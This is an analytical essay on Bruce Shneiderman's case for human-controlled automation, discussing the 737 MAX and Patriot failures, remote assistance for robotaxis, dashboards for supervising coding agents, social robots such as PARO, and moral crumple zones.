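| What is measured as success? | How rarely the machine leaves its safe limits, and how rarely the backup takes over needlessly | How quickly and correctly operators notice and fix problems |

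### The Boeing 737 MAX

In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman blames an "autonomy-first approach" for several deadly failures. Official investigators have closely examined two of them, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Patriot missile system's mistakes.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the plane is already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that adjusted the tail to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the side of the nose. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, as Shneiderman (2022) notes in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*.

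Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air plane had a miscalibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The manual didn't describe MCAS. On the plane's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. They didn't write this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it.

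These findings support Shneiderman's demands for comprehensible automation and a good record, but not his explanation of how the designers went wrong. In a February 2020 paper, Shneiderman wrote that the designers believed their system could not fail. But Boeing had considered a failure of MCAS, and assumed that pilots would recognize and correct it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had already found that Boeing's simulations left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. In its safety case, Boeing thus relied on human supervision and overestimated it.

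The second crash also shows that an override is not enough by itself. Boeing had by then told airlines how to cut the power to the tail motor, and the Ethiopian crew did so. But the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later commented that the crew's handling of the engines and the electric trim also contributed.

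Auto GCAS also takes over the controls when it detects danger, but its requirements address many of the problems that brought down these planes. It stays inactive when a supporting subsystem fails, alerts pilots when it is acting, and performs a maneuver they already know from training. Boeing could have made MCAS much safer without adding to pilots' work in normal flight.

### The Patriot missile system

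The Patriot is an American air defense system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

A 2005 report on Patriot by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, largely supports Shneiderman's view. The board found that the operating procedure was mostly automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles, so even if mistakes were very rare, Patriot was likely to hit friendly planes. The board also blamed poor aircraft identification equipment and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace.

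But Patriot's human supervisors also failed. According to a British board of inquiry, the software classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the Patriot's radar, and the plane did not respond to the identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. In *Patriot Wars*, the army psychologist John Hawley argues that the Army had turned its crews into supervisors of automation without training them adequately.

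Giving people more of the decision doesn't remove the danger either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis system, and concludes from a separate case study of pilots that no single design philosophy is perfect. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Navy investigators found that the system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending toward the ship.

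### Why supervisors lose their readiness

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the main objection to control centers in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to watch the automation and handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators who rarely run a process by hand lose the skill to do it, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

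Mica Endsley restated the problem in 2017 as the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over successfully. In a 1995 experiment, she and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with help from an automated system that later failed. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

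This is a more serious problem for control centers than for tele-bots such as the da Vinci. A surgeon at the console is busy throughout the operation, while a control-room operator may have nothing to do for hours. Shneiderman accepts that fatigue, distraction and complacency make people less vigilant, and suggests using AI to keep operators engaged and give them immediate feedback. That could wake a drowsy driver, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill. Regular practice would, which is why airlines send pilots back to simulators.

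Companies can also reorganize the job so that nobody has to watch a screen where little happens. At Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, far longer than Bainbridge's half hour, but their job is to answer requests from trucks, for example about an unusual road closure. Aurora also limits their use of personal devices in the workspace and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks. This approach removes much of the strain of monitoring, but it works only if the truck can detect when it needs help.

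Some tasks leave no time for a person to help, however alert. Ron Baecker, another researcher in human-computer interaction, worries in his review of Shneiderman's book about self-driving cars, care for older people and autonomous weapons, where people will have, or will think they have, too little time for human control. The instructor in Arizona could see what was wrong and still couldn't save his student. Distance adds further delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way between the company's robotaxis and its American assistance centers. If a person needed just one second to react, a car traveling at 30 miles per hour would cover about 17 meters before their instruction arrived.

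Shneiderman accepts that people can't control everything from moment to moment. In his book, which The Next Web quotes, he writes that where speed requires autonomy, "great care and constant review of performance" will make it safer. For airbags and pacemakers, he recommends careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. This amounts to assured autonomy, in which people control the design and review instead of the action itself. So his advice for the fastest and most dangerous tasks is close to that of the people he disagrees with.

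### How many machines one person can supervise

A control center saves labor only if each operator can look after several machines. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a way to estimate how many, which they called fan-out. Interaction time is how long a machine needs a person's attention, and neglect time is how long it can then work well without any:

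machines per operator = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

If a robot needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nine, one person can handle up to (1 + 9) / 1 = 10 robots, but only if the operator is busy every minute and the robots' requests never overlap. Real requests do overlap. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, each of the ten robots would wait an average of about two minutes for the operator. With five robots, the average wait would be about half a minute. A two-minute wait is probably acceptable for a search robot that has stopped in front of a blocked door, but it is too long for a car that has stopped in traffic.

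The formula also leaves out the time people need to remember what a machine was doing before they can help it. This makes interaction time longer for someone who switches among ten machines than for someone who looks after two.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. If all the vehicles were on the road and each request took one minute, each vehicle could ask for help at most once every 43 minutes under the formula. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting.

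Nobody outside the company can say how much of that time its agents spend helping. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often people assist their vehicles, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026). Cruise, a rival whose owner stopped funding robotaxis in 2024, had disclosed in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time and that it had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates the formula would allow 25 to 50 cars per agent, so Cruise kept some staff in reserve.

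Reserves matter because requests can arrive all at once. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation from an agent first. Waymo said that the spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion. An average of 43 cars per agent is a poor guide to the workload on a night when hundreds of cars request confirmation at once.

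In 2020 Shneiderman suggested regional centers, like those for air traffic, that would manage thousands of cars, track near misses and change speeds to suit the weather. Waymo's agents instead answer questions, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo says they do not continuously monitor any vehicle. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car. This arrangement is closer to assured autonomy with remote advice. Many of these cars also have a backup much like the one in Simplex, and typically pull over if they lose contact with the center. Tesla's system is closer to a tele-bot than Waymo's, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

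The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car's software did not catch the mistake. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driver's license. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and they need only a local license.

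A good log would help settle such questions. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software, and links the session to that person. If a truck crashes during a session, the company's safety staff must analyze it.

### Control centers for software agents

Companies now sell control centers for software agents too. GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, announced Agent HQ in October 2025. Its "mission control" screen lets a programmer give tasks to several coding agents, follow their progress and redirect them. Google's Antigravity and Microsoft's Agent 365 followed in November. Antigravity has a similar screen. Agent 365, which is meant for IT departments, lists an organization's agents, shows which data and systems they use, and lets staff restrict the agents' access.

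These products offer many of the functions of a control room, including goals, status displays, ways to intervene and logs. Prediction is harder, because an agent's written plan may change as soon as a test fails, whereas a grid operator can see a reasonable forecast of the next few hours.

Fan-out also works differently for agents, because the person spends most of their time checking finished work. If an agent works for 45 minutes and a programmer needs 15 minutes to review the result, the programmer can supervise four agents. If a better model does the same job in 15 minutes, the number drops to two. The programmer gets more done, but has no breaks between reviews and has a strong incentive to make each review shorter. Shorter reviews also give the programmer less practice at reading the code, which brings back Bainbridge's problem.

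## Social robots and active appliances

The fourth pair covers machines that work among people with no special training, in homes, shops and care facilities. Shneiderman thinks these machines should be good appliances and not imitate people. According to the HFES review, he accepts that social robots can entertain and might provide company for older people, but he would rather designers improve products such as thermostats and ovens. His argument draws on the history of machines and the psychology of their users.

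### Mumford on early machines

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), a history of technology, the American writer Lewis Mumford argued that inventors tend to start by copying living things and make real progress only when they stop. He called this difficulty the "obstacle of animism". Henderson explains in *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine* that as long as people expected a ship to behave like a living creature, they could hardly pick out the one function they needed and build a mechanism for it. *The Role of Dissociation in Technology Innovation* (2018) notes that Mumford called picking out the function "dissociation".

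Flight is one of Mumford's examples. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward. Inventors who copied the flapping failed. Aircraft flew once a fixed wing provided the lift and an engine with a propeller provided the thrust. Mumford also mentions Jacques de Vaucanson, an 18th-century French inventor. Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that appeared to eat, digest and excrete, but engineers remember him for his loom.

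Shneiderman expects computers and robots to develop in the same way. Some banks introduced their early cash machines as characters, such as Tillie the Teller. Banks later dropped the characters and kept the screen, the keypad and the slot for the money.

The pattern fits lifting, weaving and paying out cash, because a machine can do these without seeming alive. It is less helpful for a robot whose job is to comfort someone. A robotic seal comforts people through its fur, eyes and voice, so removing them would not produce a more mature version of the same machine. Designers of such robots can still depart from nature, though. Takanori Shibata, who invented the seal robot PARO, chose a seal partly because few people have held one, whereas they would compare a robotic cat with real cats.

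### From social responses to social machines

Nass's fallacy is to conclude that machines should be social because people respond to them socially. This conclusion also requires that people be better off with a social machine than with the best alternative. A strong social response to a machine doesn't show that people are better off with it.

Shneiderman also cites three problems that Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan sees in human-like robots. People may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, or have wrong ideas about what they are for. For example, a widower might keep a faulty robot because he is fond of it, assume it will call an ambulance if he falls, or ask it which of his pills he can skip.

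Some social machines may be better than plain ones, even if an argument for them is a fallacy, and the way to find out is to build both. Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal did this in a study published in 2008. They gave each of 45 people who wanted to lose weight a small robot with a head and eyes, a computer running the same program, or a paper log. People recorded their eating and exercise for an average of about 51 days with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 on paper. The social design did better at keeping people recording, which is not the same as helping them lose more weight.

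### Two designs for a pill dispenser

The table applies the five design questions to a device that helps an older woman take her medication. Both versions could have the same compartments, clock and lock.

| Question | Built as a social robot | Built as an active appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and starts an action? | A relative or nurse enters the schedule. The robot starts a conversation when it detects her and works the reminder in. | She or a relative sets the times, and the dispenser opens at those times. |
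| What does the user see? | A face that turns toward her, with a friendly voice | A light, the time of the next dose and the number of pills left |
| How can the user intervene or undo? | By telling the robot to wait, after which it may try to persuade her | By pressing "later" or "skip", or by changing the schedule |
| Who answers for failure? | The maker and whoever set it up, though she may feel that the robot let her down | The maker and whoever filled it and set the times |
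| What is measured as success? | How often she talks to it, and whether she feels less lonely | The share of doses she takes on time |

The last row matters most. Robot makers who measure conversations could count a month as a success even if she missed a third of her pills, while dispenser makers who measure only doses won't notice that she has spoken to nobody since Sunday. The makers of either version could measure both conversations and doses, and a fair comparison would require both measurements.

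Active appliances do not always give people much control. Shneiderman's 2021 slides list thermostats, coffee makers, rice cookers, dishwashers, washers, dryers and the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, as active appliances. Yet his book, according to a ZDNET review, opens by contrasting the Roomba, which gives its users very little control, with the digital camera. An owner can choose when a Roomba runs and which rooms it cleans, but not how it gets around a chair. This is probably fine for a vacuum cleaner, since few people care what route it takes. The pair is therefore mainly about whether a machine is presented as a social being, and much less about how much of the work a person directs.

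### Washing clothes with a humanoid

The washing machine is a household example of Mumford's dissociation, because it separates the task of moving soapy water through cloth from the human arms that used to do it. It cleans a whole load at once by turning a drum full of water, soap and clothes, which no person could do by hand. A humanoid robot that copied a person at a washboard would need hands to grip wet cloth, cameras to find the stains and enough balance to lean over a tub, none of which a washing machine has.

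The comparison depends on the task staying the same from week to week and on people having adapted the surroundings to the machine. Over a century, houses and clothes changed to suit the washing machine. It needs a water supply, a drain and a power outlet, and clothing companies sew in labels showing which program to use.

The washing machine also automates only the middle of the job. Someone still has to pick up socks from under the bed, separate the wool, load the drum, fold everything and put it in the right drawers. These steps vary between homes and from day to day, and they take place in rooms built for human bodies. A single-purpose machine for each step would be expensive, and together the machines would fill the house. This is the best argument for a general-purpose robot with arms. In 2025 the American company Figure showed its humanoid robot loading clothes into an ordinary washing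 machine.

Several companies have since offered or announced robots for this kind of work. In October 2025 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-covered humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries planned from 2026. For chores that NEO can't do by itself, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely through a virtual-reality headset. This lets a stranger see inside the home. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot that month, an employee was operating it, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. Figure also announced a robot designed for homes, Figure 03, that October. In January 2026 LG showed CLOiD, which has two arms and five-fingered hands on a wheeled base.

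CLOiD's wheels slightly support Mumford's view, because LG gave the robot the humanlike hands its job needs but not legs. Hands and legs raise a different question from faces and small talk, since a robot could fold shirts with humanlike fingers and never speak. Someone evaluating a home humanoid therefore has to judge its body and its behavior separately.

### The products that failed

Shneiderman supports his case with a list of commercial failures. Four of them show how varied the list is.

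| Product | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Postal Buddy | A kiosk in American post offices where customers could change their address or buy stamps | The Postal Service canceled the program in 1993. |
| Jibo | A talking tabletop robot with a round screen for a face, at $899 | The company collapsed in 2018, about a year after the first deliveries. |
| Kuri | A small rolling home robot with blinking eyes and a camera | Mayfield Robotics, which belonged to Bosch, stopped making it in 2018 and refunded advance orders. |
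| Pepper | A child-sized humanoid that SoftBank sold to shops and households from 2015 | SoftBank paused production in 2020 after making about 27,000. |

Shneiderman contrasts these with the Roomba, thermostats and cash machines, which millions of people use. The contrast is real, but the two groups differ in many ways besides social design. Each of the successful machines does one job that people already wanted done. Jibo could tell jokes, take photos and turn its head toward whoever was speaking, and it cost more than most vacuum cleaners. Postal Buddy had few social features besides its name.

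Jibo also came out at a bad time. Breazeal's company crowdfunded it in 2014, the year Amazon released the Echo, a smart speaker. By the time Jibo reached its buyers, the Echo did more and sold for a fraction of the price. The Echo has no face, which fits Shneiderman's argument, but it answers to the name Alexa and speaks in a woman's voice. Jibo therefore lost to a product that had fewer social features but still had some.

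Appliances also fail. Juicero sold a Wi-Fi-connected juice press, originally for $699, and closed in 2017 after reporters found that they could squeeze its juice packs by hand. Nobody took this as evidence that appliances should be more like social robots. Listing failed social robots beside successful appliances leaves out successful social robots and, above all, failed appliances, and the failure rates can't be compared without both.

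### What iRobot's bankruptcy shows

iRobot, the maker of Shneiderman's favorite household robot, also failed. The company, which introduced the Roomba in 2002, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 after stronger competition, layoffs and a falling share price. Amazon had agreed in 2022 to buy it for about $1.7 billion but gave up after the European Union signaled its objection, according to WBUR's *Mass.-based iRobot files for bankruptcy protection; will be taken private under restructuring* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported that the plan would wipe out the company's common stock. iRobot (2026) announced that Picea, a Chinese company that was already its main manufacturer and lender, had taken full ownership in January 2026.

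iRobot's failure is almost no evidence against the appliance design. When it filed for bankruptcy, the company still had 42 percent of the American market for robot vacuums, according to Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*. The research firm IDC (2025) counted 17.42 million shipments worldwide in the first three quarters of 2025, up 18.7 percent from a year earlier. The top five brands, including Roborock and Ecovacs, were all Chinese. IDC attributes their lead to faster product cycles, aggressive pricing and features such as obstacle recognition and docks that empty the robot's dust bin.

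iRobot has since tried to catch up. Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, describes the models it launched in the United States in July. The most expensive one maps rooms with a laser, uses cameras to avoid obstacles, and has a roller mop that slides outward to reach the edge of a wall. A cover rolls over the mop to keep it from wetting the carpet. After more than two decades, the company is still competing on how well its robots clean.

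The cameras in robot vacuum cleaners raise a privacy concern that people usually associate with companion robots, because a vacuum cleaner that can recognize a sock also records the inside of its owner's home. As part of its restructuring, iRobot created a separate American subsidiary, governed by a board of US citizens, to protect American customers' data from its foreign owner. A plain appearance may make the privacy problem worse, because people tend to notice a robot's eyes more readily than a lens in its bumper.

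If competition and pricing explain why iRobot failed, they might also explain why Jibo did, so Shneiderman can't excuse the Roomba's maker on these grounds while blaming Jibo's failure on its face. The robot vacuum market as a whole is stronger evidence. Many rival companies now sell robot vacuums, in growing numbers, which shows that people want them at today's prices and that demand doesn't depend on one firm's management. Sales don't show whether a popular product benefits its buyers, or whether a robot vacuum with a personality would have sold better, since hardly anyone could buy one.

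### AI companions without a body

AI companions have also made the argument from sales riskier for Shneiderman. These are chatbots that their makers present as friends, partners or confidants, often with a name, a backstory and a memory of earlier conversations. In 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one at least a few times a month.

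In a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill that FlowingData quotes, Shneiderman calls the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea" because it won't die. It persists partly because people want such machines. In his book, he wrote that human-like designs succeed only as entertainment, crash-test dummies and medical mannequins, and that he didn't expect this to change. He was writing about robots, and he may still be right about them. But a software companion needs no motors, costs little to try and can talk about nearly anything, so it avoids most of what made Jibo disappointing. Its success suggests that Jibo's problem may have been its poor conversation and high price more than its attempt to be social.

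In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. These effects were mostly short-term. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different voices and topics of conversation with ChatGPT and followed them for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

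Both findings matter for a company that sells companions. If lonely people use the product most, time spent with it is a misleading measure of success, for the same reason that counting conversations is misleading for the pill dispenser. Companion products are a more serious case of Nass's fallacy than a kiosk called Buddy, because a company can now measure every day how readily people respond socially and improve its product to exploit that readiness.

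### The PARO trials

The best evidence on physical social robots comes from dementia care. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed PARO, a 57-centimeter robotic baby seal, on the principles of animal therapy. PARO responds to stroking and speech by moving its flippers, tilting its head, blinking and making sounds, and it can learn a name.

The largest trial is by Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*. They studied 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Those in the second did the same with a plush toy that looked like PARO, and those in the third received usual care.

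Residents with PARO looked at it and talked to it more than those with the toy did with theirs. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care. But PARO was not significantly better than the toy at improving mood or reducing agitation, and the three groups didn't differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. A related economic analysis by Mervin and colleagues found that the toy was slightly better value for reducing agitation.

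This trial is close to the comparison that Shneiderman says Nass left out, because the two seals looked alike and only one behaved like an animal. The behavior added engagement. For someone who hardly speaks all day, talking to a seal for a few minutes may be worth having even if it doesn't show up on a questionnaire. But the trial gives a care home that mainly wants calmer residents little reason to buy the robot before trying the toy. Because the plush toy isn't an active appliance, the trial also doesn't show how PARO would compare with one, such as a music player that starts a resident's favorite songs.

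*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in six Japanese group homes. Staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, announced that it was there and otherwise stayed out of the way. Some homes did this once a week for a month and others three times a week. The analysis covered 85 residents.

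Care workers rated the burden of the residents' symptoms on a 60-point scale. The burden fell by 2.8 points in the homes with three sessions a week and rose by 0.5 in the others, a statistically significant difference. Symptom severity, rated on a 36-point scale, fell by about 2 points more with three sessions, but this difference was not significant. Inoue and colleagues still call the improvement clinically meaningful and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample.

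There are several reasons to treat even the result on burden with caution:

- The trial had no group without PARO, so it can show only whether more sessions are better than fewer.
- The two groups started from different levels. The average burden score was 9.5 in the homes with one weekly session and 5.8 in the others.
- The chief care workers who recorded the scores worked in the homes, where they could hardly miss how often the seal appeared.
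- Inoue and colleagues had planned for 147 residents, but the pandemic ended the trial in March 2020. The paper is recent and the data are not.
- They left out anyone who showed an aversion to PARO.

Results from smaller studies are mixed. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, includes a New Zealand trial in which 17 people spent time with PARO and 17 did crafts, watched movies or played bingo. After 12 weeks there was no main effect on quality of life, though depression and loneliness had fallen slightly. Residents touched and talked to PARO more than they did a resident dog. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a 2023 systematic review, includes seven studies in which PARO had significant effects on well-being. In three, quality of life stayed the same or improved, apparently over seven to ten weeks. In two others, people needed less medication for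 symptoms such as anxiety.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. PARO looks better when compared with usual care, which may include no activity, than when compared with bingo. A social robot could be better than no activity and still be a poor substitute for a visitor.

### Whether long-term studies exist

Shneiderman has asked for long-term studies of social robots, since people may enjoy a new device for a few weeks and then ignore it. Most trials of PARO are too short to show whether interest lasts, typically running from a few weeks to about three months. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a 2019 review, describes a relatively large 12-week trial in Spain, with 110 residents, that compared PARO with a live dog and routine care.

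In one longer study outside care homes, Maartje de Graaf and colleagues put 70 rabbit-shaped robots in people's homes for six months and asked people why they had refused or stopped using them. They concluded that a home robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, but needs a useful function to keep people interested over time. This supports Shneiderman, although it also suggests that social appeal helps in the early weeks.

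New York State has run a much larger program since 2022, giving hundreds of older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop device with a head that moves like a lamp. The state's Office for the Aging reported in 2023 that loneliness had fallen by 95 percent among users. That figure is based on users' own reports, without a comparison group, so ElliQ's effect can't be separated from the effect of receiving a free gift and some attention. Answering Shneiderman would require a randomized trial that lasts a year or more and compares a social robot with a plain device. The trials so far have been either randomized but short or long but uncontrolled.

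### How owners treated the Roomba

Roomba owners treated the robot socially even though it has no face and can't hold a conversation. Ja-Young Sung and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 30 owners for their 2007 paper "My Roomba Is Rambo". Many had given the robot a name, a gender or a personality. They worried when it got stuck, rearranged furniture to make its work easier and showed it off to other people. Some enjoyed cleaning more as a result.

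These owners had bought the robot and were fond of it, so they might not be typical. Sung, Rebecca Grinter and Henrik Christensen therefore gave Roombas to 30 households and followed them for six months, making 149 home visits. They found that they could observe a household's settled habits only after about two months, because the robot's novelty affected the early weeks. By this measure, a one-month trial such as the one in Japan is too short to show much about lasting use, and even a 12-week trial includes only a few weeks of settled use.

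Sung and colleagues described three roles that the robot played in these homes. It was a tool that cleaned the floor and an agent that people named, greeted and scolded. It was also a mediator that changed how members of the household dealt with each other and with their home, for example by getting people to clean who had rarely done so before. Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University saw something similar when she gave six families either a Roomba or an ordinary stick vacuum. The Roomba changed who cleaned and how, while the stick vacuum changed very little.

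So an active appliance still has social meaning, because a device that moves by itself, bumps into things and seems to look for its dock gives people enough to imagine a character. Shneiderman could reply that this is harmless, and even useful, because the Roomba provided the benefits that Sung and colleagues observed, although nobody designed it to invite affection or gave it a personality. That reply is convincing for the early models, but the company's app now invites owners to name their robot.

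This matters more when owners can't easily check the result. Someone who calls a vacuum cleaner Rambo can still see whether the floor is clean. But a woman who has named her pill dispenser and grown fond of it can't tell by looking at it whether her daughter filled the compartments correctly, and she may be less inclined to check.

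## Whether human control settles who is responsible

If a pill dispenser gives an older woman the wrong dose, someone must be responsible, perhaps the daughter who filled the dispenser or the company that made it. Shneiderman reasons this way about all four pairs. People and organizations can be morally or legally responsible but computers can't, so he wants designers to build and describe their systems as under human control.

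He had already made this argument in 2007, when he reminded designers, programmers and operators that they are legally liable for their systems, including those they call autonomous. He worried that designers who use that word may assume high reliability and so give operators less feedback, fewer ways to intervene and no record of what happened. One of his examples was early airbags, which saved an estimated 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States but may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year by inflating in low-speed crashes. Developers then improved them and let drivers change the settings when a child was in the passenger seat.

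In 2007 Shneiderman recommended features for monitoring, control and logging. The 2020 paper that introduced the four pairs extended this preference for human control to metaphors. In his book, Shneiderman approves of the US Air Force calling its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned", because the new name makes it clearer who is responsible. Many of the pilots work in Nevada, far from the aircraft they fly, and they are responsible for missions that often kill people.

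### Which people are responsible

The premise about computers holds up well. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion and ordered it to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

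Legislators could still make a machine legally responsible, since companies are legal persons without being human. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Such a status would help victims only if the robot had money to pay them, and that money would have to come from a person or a company.

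The next step of the argument is weaker, because the fact that computers can't be responsible doesn't show that the person using one controls it or should take the blame. Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applications and has a loan officer approve each result. If the program treats some applicants unfairly, the people who might be responsible include its developers, the managers who bought it and the officer. Some human is responsible even if the officer can change nothing.

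### Search dogs as teammates

Shneiderman also uses responsibility as a reason not to call machines teammates. But in *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion among human-factors researchers, McCarthy (2023) notes that supporters of machine teammates often point to search-and-rescue dogs. Handlers readily call their dogs partners, even though a dog can't be sued or prosecuted, and its handler directs it and answers for how the two of them work. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University adds that calling a machine a teammate doesn't mean that it is in control or resembles a human. She suggests thinking of machine teammates as members of another species.

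The law also covers dogs without treating them as either responsible or fully controlled. In many American states, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before. A legislature could apply the same rule to a machine, whatever its maker calls it.

So a machine that bears no responsibility can still be a teammate, though not one that shares the blame. Shneiderman's case against the word "teammate" is stronger if the word leads people to forget this limit. Christopher Miller, another researcher in the discussion, says that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame a computer or robot when it does something harmful. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers also took less responsibility for work they believed came from an AI employee. The limit may be easier to forget with a chatbot than with a dog, because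 a chatbot can fluently explain itself and apologize, which nobody expects of a dog.

Calling a machine a tool doesn't give its user any power over it. The Air Force's new name for its drones, for example, didn't change their controls. Michael Rayo of Ohio State University calls the tool label dangerous because it hides how much such technologies affect how users think. A loan officer who sees a score of 31 out of 100 before opening the file will probably read the file differently.

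### The moral crumple zone

The most serious objection to Shneiderman's argument is that putting a person nominally in control can give everyone else someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

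One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's computers normally overrode any pilot action that would cause a stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the computers dropped this protection and handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

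The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots also couldn't tell from their controls what the other was doing. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

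Elish argues that regulation encourages this. An American rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Elish's claim is narrower than the metaphor may suggest. The article is about how people perceive blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Elish also says the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so they were not simply innocent. Not every accident has a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of faulty software. Its display showed that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Press reports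 blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

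| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
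| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

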